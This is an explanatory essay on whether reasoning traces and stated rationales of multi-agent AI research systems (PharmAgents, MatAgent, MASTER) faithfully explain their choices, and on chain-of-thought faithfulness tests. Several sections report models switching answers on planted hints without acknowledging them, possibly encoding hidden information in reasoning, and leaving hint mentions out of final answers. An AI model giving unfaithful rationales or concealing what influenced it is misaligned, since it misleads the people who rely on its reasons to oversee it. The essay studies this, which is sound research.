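# Do reasoning traces from multi-agent AI research systems explain scientific decisions or rationalise them afterwards?

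## What do these systems write down, and what would make the record transparent?

AI research systems are programs that do parts of scientific work with little human help, such as proposing hypotheses, planning and running experiments, and interpreting the results. Most recent systems rely on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write answers, plans and computer programs. Designers often divide the work among several model calls that exchange ordinary prose, so a finished run leaves pages of hypotheses, objections and reasons. Older automated methods leave far less to read. Black-box search, for example, uses a numerical rule to choose each candidate based on earlier scores and gives no reasons in words.

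The system's prose looks like an explanation of how it reached its choices, but it may instead be post-hoc rationalisation, a reason written for a choice that something else had already determined. Telling the two apart requires some vocabulary and a clear idea of where each piece of text came from.

### One research cycle

In an invented example, a laboratory is looking for a metal catalyst to help turn carbon dioxide into fuel. One model call, the proposer, receives a description of the goal and suggests copper, nickel, silver and zinc, with a paragraph in favour of each. A critic reads the paragraphs and objects that carbon monoxide tends to poison nickel. A selector reads the proposals, the objections and a table of past results, then names one metal and gives a reason. A robot runs the experiment and returns a yield. An interpreter writes a sentence or two of conclusions from the yield,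 which are added to the history before the next round begins.

Any of these roles may be played by an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. For instance, the selector might look up prices before it commits. A scaffold is the program around the model that writes its prompts, routes its tool calls and stores its history. A multi-agent pipeline is a system in which several model calls with different roles pass text to one another. In a survey of such systems, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give manager, worker and critic as typical roles. The same model can play all of them under different instructions.

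A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text of a run. It includes thoughts, messages between agents, and rationales, which are the reasons an agent gives for particular choices. The run log contains the trace as well as the prompts, tool calls, code and raw results.

### Four kinds of text that pass for reasoning

Current models often write long working notes before they answer, in which they try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon what fails. Outsiders rarely see these raw notes. OpenAI does not expose them for its hosted models, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, says that no display setting returns them. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. A user in *Purpose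 of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, notes that the company's gpt-oss gives full access.

Providers instead offer a summary of the reasoning. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The summary therefore cannot influence the answer and can only describe, accurately or not, text that might have influenced the answer. Anthropic's newest models omit the summary unless the developer requests it. OpenAI also provides summaries only on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement.

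A rationale appears in the ordinary output because the scaffold prompts the model for it, for example by telling it to name a metal and give a reason. Anyone who has the output can read it. Language models write from left to right, so a stated reason could have influenced the word "copper" only if it came before that word. Hidden working may precede both. Asking for a rationale doesn't give access to that raw working, and Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the response.

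Researchers who write their own scaffold pass the messages between agents themselves, so they can save and publish every word. Researchers who let the provider run the agents may not be able to. In OpenAI's hosted multi-agent feature, still in beta, a root agent creates subagents and assigns them tasks. OpenAI encrypts the messages between them, so the developer can see which agent wrote to which but can't read what they wrote. The GPT-5.6 edition of OpenAI's *Multi-agent* also lists reasoning summaries as unsupported in this mode. A separate OpenAI service for agent sessions is more open. It shows text between agents "when available" and keeps each subagent's history for later inspection, though the live stream doesn't contain a full transcript.

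OpenAI's coding tool Codex also became harder to inspect in June 2026, when it began encrypting instructions between agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, developers found an unreadable string where the session history used to show a subagent's task. When the article appeared, encryption was mandatory with two GPT-5.6 models but not with the smallest, and OpenAI had given no reason for the change. Some users suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep rivals from training on the messages, while The Decoder considered privacy an equally plausible motive.

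When a research system is published, readers can usually hope to see its rationales, and also its messages if the researchers built the scaffold themselves. The raw reasoning is normally missing or only paraphrased.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish two properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is how closely a stated reason matches what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing the reason is to a reader. Correctness is a separate property, which requires that the claims in the reason are true and that they support the choice. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, treat these two conditions separately, since a model can state true premises and then draw a conclusion that does not follow.

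Each property can turn up alone, as in these invented cases:

- Faithful only. The selector rejects nickel "because it melts at 150 °C". No chemist would believe this, and it is false by some 1,300 degrees. But the system's database really does contain that figure, and when somebody corrects the entry, nickel comes back into contention.
- Plausible only. The selector writes that copper gave the best yield in three earlier rounds. A reader who never opens the results will accept this. Copper in fact came third, and the selector takes whichever metal stands at the top of its list.
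- Correct only. In another project the selector picks gold, with the reason that gold becomes an active catalyst when the particles are a few nanometres across. That is true, though a reader who knows gold as the metal that never reacts may well doubt it. The scaffold had removed every metal that was out of stock, and gold was the only one left.

People who read a rationale to judge its faithfulness are judging its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness this way, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. So chemists who score an agent's reasons are rating their plausibility and, if they look up the facts, their correctness.

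An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by learning to trust the sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

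They also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Every explanation simplifies, so a persistent critic will always find somewhere it diverges from the model. It is more useful to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. For example, a research pipeline's stated reasons might closely reflect how it chose a solvent but barely reflect how it decided to stop experimenting.

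### What can drive a decision

The cause of a choice may be the computation inside one model call, the messages between agents, or the scaffold's rules and data.

Inside a single call, training may have left the model with a strong association between copper and carbon dioxide, two things that chemistry papers constantly mention together. That pull needs no help from the prompt, and it need not show up in the text. Liu and colleagues write one step of an agent's behaviour as a product:

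$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot\pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $z_t$ the thought and $a_t$ the action, and each $\pi$ gives the probability of what comes before the bar given what comes after it. The agent produces a thought from the history, then an action from the history and the thought. The equation doesn't specify how much weight the thought gets. An agent that wrote $z_t$ and then acted on $h_t$ alone would also satisfy it, and experiments on single models try to measure how often something like this happens.

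Messages between agents can also influence the decision. The critic's objection may cause the selector to reject nickel, or the selector may ignore it and reject nickel because of its price.

The scaffold can also affect which candidate is chosen, but it is easy to overlook because it produces no arguments. It may sort the candidates by past yield before passing them to the selector, cut old rounds from the history to save space, or exclude any metal that the robot tested in the last two rounds. The agents' rationales may not mention these steps because the agents may have no information about them.

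Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, similarly separate the model's token-by-token choices from the scaffold's handling of prompts, tools, memory and the order of steps. Across more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in task success, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. Scaffolds may still matter in a multi-agent pipeline, because the comparison covered only two single-agent loops that differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. It also measured task success, which can barely change even when a scaffold rule determines a particular choice, for example by excluding a metal.

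These layers did not come apart in DENDRAL, the program that Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed in 1965 and that Ríos-García and colleagues hold up as the contrast to today's agents. DENDRAL inferred the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a measurement of the masses of the molecule's fragments. It generated candidate structures, matched them against the spectrum and eliminated those that failed. Explicit rules did the work, and a user could inspect every step. If somebody asked why the program had dropped a structure, the answer was the rule that dropped it; without that rule, the structure would have stayed in. The explanation was faithful because it was the mechanism. (It was not thereby correct. A bad rule gives a perfectly faithful account of a mistake.)

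In a language-model pipeline, only the scaffold has this property, because the line of code that bars a recently tested metal both states the rule and enforces it. For a model call, experiments are needed to determine how the written reason relates to the choice.

### Changing one thing and running it again

The basic experiment is an intervention, in which a tester changes one element of a run, holds the rest fixed, and sees whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an early form called erasure. The tester deletes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and expects a different decision, or deletes the unimportant parts and expects the same one.

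Ríos-García and colleagues inserted steps from earlier successful or failed attempts into an agent's history before it started, using either the first one or two steps or nearly the whole attempt. On routine computational workflows, one or two successful steps raised the success rate above normal. On tasks where the agent had to work out something hidden, such as the identity of an unknown compound, only a nearly complete successful attempt helped. Because the inserted steps contained reasoning, tool calls and results together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the data.

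An example, with invented details and numbers, shows how to distinguish them. The laboratory's selector now works in two calls. In the first, it writes a rationale for choosing copper, which is that copper holds carbon monoxide neither too tightly nor too loosely. In the second, it reads that rationale along with the table of past yields and names one of the four metals. Because model outputs vary from run to run, the laboratory repeats the second call ten times under each condition.

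| What the selector reads in the second call | Runs in which it picks copper |
|---|---|
| Rationale and past results, unaltered | 8 of 10 |
| Past results only, rationale deleted | 8 of 10 |
| Rationale kept, copper's past results swapped with zinc's | 3 of 10 |

Deleting the rationale didn't change the selector's choice, but swapping the yields made a large difference. The selector seems to pick copper mainly because of the yields, which are missing from the rationale.

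That reading is fair, but ten runs per row support it only weakly. If the swap had no effect, a gap as wide as 8 against 3 would still appear about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), and the two identical scores of 8 are compatible with a real difference of 30 percentage points. If the scores were 80 and 30 in a hundred runs each, chance would no longer be a serious explanation.

The deletion shows that the selector did not need the written words, but even with more runs it could not rule out that carbon monoxide played a part, because the model may know the same chemistry and work through it again in the second call. Jacovi and Goldberg note that methods which score the importance of separate parts of an input assume that those parts contribute independently, and a rationale that repeats what the model already knows violates that assumption. Replacing the rationale with one that argues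 for silver would be a harder test, but it would answer the slightly different question of whether a contrary reason can override the choice. Cox and colleagues found that single models can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

The swap shows that the past results affect the choice, but not that the selector weighed them sensibly or even read them. If the scaffold sorts the metals by yield, swapping the yields also moves copper down the list, and a selector that always picked the top line would produce the same numbers. To rule this out, the laboratory would have to repeat the swap with the order fixed. The three runs that still chose copper may reflect the rationale, the model's training, or chance, since random picks among four metals would land on copper about as often.

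Such tests require the reasoning trace and a run log with the exact prompts, the model version, the raw results and the scaffold's code, so that somebody else can recreate the decision and change one part of it. For its hosted models from GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI discards stored reasoning if a developer edits anything that came before it, and the company gives rewriting an earlier tool result as an example. An experimenter who swaps the yields halfway through such a run therefore also removes the hidden reasoning that followed them. Making the swap before the model's first call avoids this.

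## Why are agent systems called more interpretable than black-box search?

Chemists have software that predicts how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, or that designs new molecules to fit one. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PharmAgents* that these programs give results without reasons, so experts have little basis for trusting them or catching their mistakes. Their system, also called PharmAgents, takes the name of a disease and produces a shortlist of candidate drugs. Its language-model agents run the specialised programs and write down reasoning for every output. Gao and colleagues call this interpretability the system's key advantage. Researchers make similar claims for other agent systems, including BioDiscoveryAgent, which picks genes for laboratory experiments.

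### What written reasons offer a scientist

The claim is most convincing in the part of PharmAgents that improves a molecule. A design agent reads how the molecule interacts with the protein, suggests an edit and states its intended effect. A second agent makes the edit, a docking program predicts how the new molecule fits in the protein, and a reflection agent compares the result with the intended effect. A chemist reading this record can see whether the edit achieved its stated aim and can object in plain words, which a language model can use without retraining. A chemist given only a score could do neither. These benefits remain even if the design agent misreports how it chose the edit, because the chemist can check the stated aim against the new molecule.

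PharmAgents can also choose different molecules for the same protein when the disease changes. For Parkinson's disease, its agents specify molecules that can pass from the blood into the brain, and for asthma they specify molecules that stay out. These requirements make chemical sense, and the disease evidently affects the choice. But the disease and the written requirements change together, so the example doesn't show how much the requirements contributed to the choice.

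Elsewhere, the stated reasons are less closely tied to the decision. To choose which protein structures a drug should target, an agent picks the best ten from a list, then picks the best ten again with the list reversed. The scaffold keeps the structures that appear in both selections, or the first from each if there is no overlap. Gao and colleagues sensibly added this rule to reduce the influence of list order. Another agent then receives the reasoning and writes a report on the disease and the merits of the chosen proteins. Its claims about a protein's medical promise may be true, and in one test human experts judged 16 of 18 structures appropriate. But a structure may have been kept because it came first in one of two selections that had no structures in common.

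Gao and colleagues sometimes treat the agents' prose as direct evidence of what caused their decisions. When the model DeepSeek-R1 gave low scores to molecules that should have been easy to make, they concluded from its explanations that it had focused too much on pieces missing from the starting materials. They may be right, but this assumes that the explanations faithfully describe how the model reached its scores.

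*Accelerated Inorganic Materials Design with Generative AI Agents* (Takahara, Mizoguchi and Liu, 2025) makes the same claim of interpretability for MatAgent, which proposes crystals with a chosen formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). Many rival generators search a latent space, a numerical map on which a step has no obvious chemical meaning. MatAgent's language model instead proposes a substitution and generates a written reason for it. Other models then predict the crystal's structure and energy, and the results are fed back to the language model for its next attempt.

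Takahara and colleagues call interpretability a key advantage, but they also say that the physics and chemistry in the reasoning may be wrong and that their system doesn't check it. In their sample reasons, GPT-4o proposes replacing strontium with calcium because the smaller atom will hold oxygen more strongly. Elsewhere it predicts stronger ionic bonding from replacing calcium with barium, a much larger atom, alongside a second substitution. Another model, o3-mini, suggests replacing silicon with germanium because germanium's larger size might strengthen the bonds. These are different compounds, so the reasons don't strictly contradict each other. But if a smaller atom and a larger one can both count in favour of a swap, atomic size doesn't explain much about why the model chose either.

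MatAgent's prompt asks for the reason before the composition, so the reason could influence the choice. The comparison that might have tested this removed the written reason along with access to memory, the periodic table and a materials database, so it can't isolate the reason's effect. GPT-4o reached the target in 25% of runs without these components, against 45% with the full system. But o3-mini succeeded more often without them, largely by proposing hafnium oxide, a well-known stable compound, about 60% of the time.

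### Training a model to explain its picks

PharmAgents and MatAgent get their reasons by asking a model for them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning*, instead trained a model to produce them. Automated machine learning uses software to choose the design and training settings of another model. Hu and colleagues turn each option into a digit, so a complete design is a string of digits. The trained model reads earlier strings and their scores, then picks the most promising string from a pool of new ones.

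Hu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B to reason in words before each pick. They collected 2,500 search steps on each of two tasks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the reasoning into six patterns. Early in a search, the model mostly described taking a successful string and choosing a close variant. Later in the search, its reasoning depended on the task. On image classification, it more often described looking for a particular digit in a particular position, while on the harder task of designing an image generator, it shifted to describing combinations of digits. Hu and colleagues present this as a view of the model's internal decision-making.

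The training gives little support for that reading. It rewarded the model for picking the best candidate and for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format, so the model could earn the full reward with reasoning unrelated to its pick. Part of the early pattern may also come from the scaffold, which uses evolutionary search to fill some of the pool with close variants of successful strings before the model receives it.

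The model that writes out its reasoning, Qwen3-8B, also didn't run the main searches. Hu and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-8B for those to avoid the overhead of long written reasoning, and they call Qwen3-8B a "faithful proxy" for it because the two perform alike. On CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, the designs the two models found reached 72.96% and 73.13% accuracy, but random search reached 72.07%. Since random search comes within about a point of both models, their similar scores are weak evidence that they choose designs in the same way.

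### What black-box search discloses

The "black box" in black-box search is the thing under study, not the search method. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, define the problem as finding the candidate $x$ with the highest score $f(x)$ when nobody has a formula for $f$ and each evaluation is expensive. After $t-1$ evaluations, the searcher has a history of candidates and scores:

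$$\mathcal{H}_{t-1} = \{(x_1,y_1),\ldots,(x_{t-1},y_{t-1})\}, \qquad y_i = f(x_i)$$

A search method picks a candidate $x_t$, receives its score, adds both to the history and repeats until the budget runs out. Methods differ in how they use the history to choose the next candidate.

Bayesian optimisation begins by fitting a surrogate model, a cheap statistical stand-in for the real experiment. For every untested candidate, the surrogate gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. A common kind, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar candidates have similar scores, so the uncertainty is small near past experiments and grows further away. An acquisition function then combines the two numbers into one, and the candidate with the highest value goes to the laboratory. A simple example is

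$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the search favours places it knows little about.

Suppose that a laboratory is tuning the temperature of a reaction and has tried 200 °C and 300 °C. With $\kappa = 2$, an invented surrogate might give these values:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Acquisition value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 °C | 52% | 5 | 62 |
| 320 °C | 60% | 6 | 72 |
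| 400 °C | 52% | 15 | 82 |

The laboratory tests 400 °C next because little is known about yields near that temperature, although the surrogate predicts a better yield at 320 °C. If the yield at 400 °C is 35%, refitting the surrogate lowers both its prediction and its uncertainty there, and the laboratory may choose 320 °C in the next round.

Evolutionary search uses a population of candidates instead of a surrogate. It keeps the best-scoring candidates, makes new ones by altering these at random or combining parts of two, scores the new ones and repeats.

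Both methods can provide an exact reason for choosing a candidate. In the example, 400 °C was chosen because its value of 82 was higher than the 72 for 320 °C. If its uncertainty had been 9 instead of 15, its value would have been 70 and the laboratory would have tested 320 °C. Anyone with the data and settings can repeat the calculation, and for evolutionary search a saved random seed reproduces the random steps as well. As with DENDRAL, the explanation is faithful because it is the procedure that produced the choice.

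But the rule contains no chemistry, so a laboratory can't learn from it that metal particles clump together at 400 °C, or whether the same thing will happen with another catalyst. A fitted surrogate may show that yield depends more on temperature than on pressure, but not why. A scientist looking for a possible mechanism will get more from an agent's paragraph, even if it is uncertain how that paragraph relates to the agent's choice.

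Agents use what the variables mean. Chen and colleagues gave agents six practical problems, such as tuning a database or laying out a chip, with the names of the task and its variables either visible or hidden. The average score was 0.595 with the names and 0.465 without them. A numerical optimiser would have performed the same either way. The difference is good evidence that domain knowledge influences an agent's choices, but it doesn't show whether the agents' written reasons described that influence.

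A search can also combine the two approaches. Chen and colleagues had an agent start a search and then handed it to TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation. The result was as good as when the agent ran the whole search (0.570 against 0.569), and better than when TuRBO did (0.475). In a combined run, TuRBO's later choices have an exact numerical explanation, and only the earlier choices depend on the agent's account.

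### MASTER's search for a metal

Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery*, offer evidence beyond the fact that their agents give reasons. They analysed the agents' choices and concluded that these were chemically grounded and that neither random sampling nor a habitual preference for certain elements could explain them.

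The MASTER agent system searches for a metal that holds carbon monoxide with a chosen strength. In the main task, a single metal atom sits on a copper surface and carbon monoxide attaches to it. The adsorption energy, in electronvolts (eV), measures how strongly it attaches, and more negative values mean a tighter hold. The agents must find one metal, among the 28 transition metals from scandium to gold, whose adsorption energy falls inside a target window. A second task uses the same metals in a sheet of carbon and nitrogen.

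MASTER's agents can set up the quantum-mechanical simulations that produce these energies. To compare ways of choosing metals, Rothfarb and colleagues instead used stored simulation results and revealed one metal's energy per round. A run ended when the agents found a metal whose energy fell inside the window. The researchers recorded 100 runs for each window at each of four levels of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much hidden working the underlying model, GPT-5, does before it answers.

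They tried four designs. In the simplest, a single agent names the next metal. In peer review, two identical agents each propose a metal and an arbitrator picks between them. In triage-ranking, a coarse selector draws up a pool, typically of four metals, and a fine selector ranks them and picks one. Triage-forms is similar, but another agent fills in a form about each metal in the pool before the fine selector decides.

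The published energies make it possible to work out how hard each target is. If $K$ of the 28 metals lie inside the window, testing metals in random order takes $29/(K+1)$ tests on average to find one:

| Target window on copper | Metals inside it | Average tests at random |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0 eV | scandium, yttrium, gold | 7.3 |
| −0.6 to −0.3 eV | titanium, chromium, manganese, copper, hafnium | 4.8 |
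| −1.2 to −0.9 eV | iron, niobium, tantalum, platinum | 5.8 |
| −2.0 to −1.6 eV | ruthenium, rhenium, osmium, iridium | 5.8 |

The single agent easily beat these figures. In the weakest-binding window, it needed an average of 3.5 tests at minimal effort and 2.6 at high effort. Triage-ranking did best overall on the copper task, saving up to 2.14 rounds compared with the single agent, and triage-forms was slightly behind.

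Rothfarb and colleagues report up to 90% fewer simulations than trial and error. This can't be an average saving, because random choice needs 7.3 tests on average and every method needs at least one, which limits the saving to 86%. The figure seems to compare how many tests each method needs before almost every run has succeeded, which is about 25 for random choice. On average, the high-effort single agent saved about 64% in the weakest-binding window, which is still a large gain when each test requires two computationally demanding simulations.

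Peer review brought no discernible gain. The two proposers agreed in about 60% of runs, and when they differed, the arbitrator sided with each about equally often. Rothfarb and colleagues attribute the disagreements mostly to chance rather than to chemistry. Yet the arbitrator had to justify every decision by comparing the two proposals, so the record would give reasons for preferring one even when chance explained the difference.

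### Were the choices chemically grounded?

The comparison with random choice shows that the agents had useful knowledge. In the weakest-binding window, the single agent at high effort named gold first in about a third of its runs, whereas random choice would do so in one run out of 28. No energies were available at that point, so the preference must have come from what GPT-5 had learned in training. GPT-5 could have worked out from electronic structure that gold should bind carbon monoxide weakly, or it could have recalled this from chemistry papers. Either would explain why it named gold first, so the first pick doesn't show which happened.

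Rothfarb and colleagues also measured how widely the choices were spread. If $p_j$ is the share of runs that pick metal $j$ in a given round, the normalised Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 28}\sum_{j=1}^{28} p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy equals 1 when the picks are spread evenly over all 28 metals and 0 when every run picks the same one. It stayed high for the random baselines, while the single agent and triage-ranking narrowed their choices as the rounds went on. Rothfarb and colleagues take low entropy as a sign of an efficient search guided by information. However, a program that worked through the metals in alphabetical order would score 0 in every round. A concentrated preference can also be wrong. At minimal effort, the single agent opened with silver in nearly every run, and silver lies just outside the window.

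Their transition maps count how often one metal follows another. In the weakest-binding window, triage-ranking moved mainly among silver, copper, zinc, nickel and gold, with frequent steps from silver to gold. Rothfarb and colleagues interpret this pattern as causal chemical reasoning rather than statistical association. The pattern fits that account, but a model that strongly associated the names copper, silver and gold could easily take the same path, because the three metals share a column of the periodic table and people have written about them together for centuries. The runs also had to end at gold, scandium or yttrium, because each continued until it found one of them.

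The keyword counts come closest to examining the written reasons. Rothfarb and colleagues searched for terms in eight categories, such as "backbonding" and "periodic trends", in 1,684 of the single agent's reasons at minimal effort and 1,215 at high effort. References to coordination (how many neighbours an atom has) were almost ten times as frequent at high effort, and references to orbital interactions were about three times as frequent. The agents also needed fewer tests at high effort, so richer explanations went along with better choices.

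Those two changes could have a common cause. Raising the effort gives the model more hidden working, which could both improve the choice and supply more technical vocabulary for the explanation, even if the explanation contributes nothing to the choice. The vocabulary also comes partly from the researchers, who told the agent in the prompt to use periodic trends and d-band theory, a standard account of how metals bind molecules. A keyword search detects whether a term is present, not whether the agent applied it correctly, so it would count "The d-band centre is irrelevant here" as a use of the concept.

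MASTER's output format puts the chosen metal first and the reasoning second, the reverse of MatAgent's order. This makes it hard to credit the written reason with the choice. If the choice is gold, "Au" is written before the explanation of gold's merits begins. The explanation may accurately summarise hidden reasoning, but it can only affect what happens afterwards.

In designs with several agents, one agent's text can affect later decisions because it becomes another agent's input. Rothfarb and colleagues compared different triage forms. With the best form, an agent sorted metals into categories such as "safe bet" and "high risk" and gave a brief rationale. Forms that required numerical predictions, such as an estimate of the d-band centre, consistently made the search worse. This suggests that the fine selector used the contents of the forms. It doesn't show whether the rationales mattered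 or only the labels, because nobody tested swapping the rationales of two metals.

### The rogue agent

One of the random baselines, the "rogue" agent, was a language model. It had instructions to choose as if rolling dice, ignore earlier results and avoid concepts such as periodic trends. Its prompt also included the reason it should give for each choice: "Randomly selected from available untested species."

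In early rounds the rogue agent favoured the 5d metals, the bottom row of the candidates, particularly iridium, osmium, rhenium and tungsten, so its choices were not random. Three of those four metals are correct answers in the strongest-binding window, where the rogue agent beat every other agentic design, including triage-ranking. In the weakest-binding window, the same preference led it away from the correct answers, and it did worse than an agent that used a real random-number generator.

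One part of the prompt banned materials reasoning, but another part, apparently left over from the single-agent design, still asked for it. The agent that seemed to ignore the ban may have been following the second instruction, but a built-in preference for the names of 5d metals explains its picks better. It favoured these tightly binding metals even when the task called for weak binding, whereas an agent reasoning about materials should have changed its picks to suit the target.

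The case shows that an agent can follow a procedure quite different from the one in its instructions and its stated reason. It doesn't show a model inventing a false explanation, because the researchers wrote the rogue agent's reason themselves. The case also weakens the argument from performance. If an agent with no chemistry in its stated reasons can outperform agents whose reasons are full of chemistry, a good success rate can't establish that chemical reasoning produced the choices. Rothfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a model's untested preferences can sometimes look like chemical intuition. They discovered the rogue agent's preference, which its stated reason would not have revealed, by counting its picks over many runs.

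## Does one model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Rothfarb and colleagues looked at the rogue agent's picks to learn how it chose. Other researchers have tested stated reasons directly, usually by giving a single model multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see when an answer changes. They then examine the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before answering.

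A chain of thought affects the answer if different text would have led to a different answer. It discloses an influence if it mentions something that affected the answer, such as a suggestion in the prompt. Either can happen without the other, so researchers need to test for each separately.

### Five tests

Suppose a model is asked how much carbon dioxide forms when 24 g of carbon burns. It writes that 24 g of carbon is 2 moles, that each mole of carbon produces one mole of carbon dioxide, and that a mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 g. It then answers 88 g.

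The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short, for instance after the first step, and ask the model for its answer. If it still answers 88 g, it didn't need to write the remaining steps. It may have done them internally or memorised the result.

A tester can instead insert an error by changing "2 moles" to "3 moles" and letting the model continue. If it answers 132 g, it used the altered number. If it answers 88 g, it may have ignored the text or noticed the mistake.

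Paraphrasing a model's reasoning changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so it can test for information hidden in the wording. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) attributes to Roger and Greenblatt the idea that models can encode information in their reasoning that human readers don't see. If the model still answers 88 g after a paraphrase, the answer probably didn't depend on such a code, though it may not have depended on the meaning either.

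To test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, a tester adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 44 g. If the model switches from 88 g to 44 g, the hint very likely caused the switch, and a reader can check whether the reasoning mentions it. The result covers only the planted influence, not any others that may have affected the answer.

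A tester with access to the model's internals can also read its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If a simple formula can predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning begins, those activations already contain information about the answer. To find out whether the model uses this information, the tester has to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

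Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-hint test in 2023. By Young's account, they found that cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues truncated, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models and found that its influence on their answers varied a lot between tasks. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

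### How often do models mention a hint?

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions covered academic subjects, and 198 of them were on graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer.

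Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. It found acknowledgement in 69.7% of the influenced answers, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models acknowledged the hint no more often than smaller ones. Young also tried a second method, which searched for phrases such as "the professor said", counted any match as acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. That method put the acknowledgement rate at 82.6%.

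| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrases and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
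| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods disagree most about the hint that a professor favours a particular answer. If a model writes that the professor favours B and that it will check for itself, then argues for B on other grounds, a phrase search counts the hint as acknowledged. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument depended on the professor's opinion, which is closer to what faithfulness means but much harder to judge. Young also cites Zaman and Srivastava, who found that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Both methods might miss such cases.

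The two methods rank the models only roughly alike, although Young says the ranking holds under both. Qwen3.5-27B comes first under the phrase search and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Scores also depend on the rest of the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

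Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, because Young ran each question only once without a hint. The sixth hint allows a rough estimate of how many, because it added no text and only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list. Models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance also produced 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row, models would have acknowledged the hint in about half of the switches it caused, instead of 35.5%. The same correction would raise the figures in the other rows by about 5 to 10 percentage points.

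Using a cruder keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select an answer, and a short answer leaves out nearly everything in the notes. Either way, someone who could read only the final answer, as is usual with a published research system, would have missed most of the mentions.

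Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Many of the influences on a research agent are presumably helpful, such as a half-remembered review article that happens to be right. If the pattern carries over, the agent will seldom mention these influences.

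### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues looked for answers in the activations of five small models, from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds. One asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. For each kind, Cox and colleagues averaged the activations that preceded "yes" answers and those that preceded "no" answers, and subtracted one from the other:

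$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

They took the activations at the last point before the reasoning began. For a new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction $\mathbf{w}$ and used the result to predict the answer. AUC, the standard measure of success, is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

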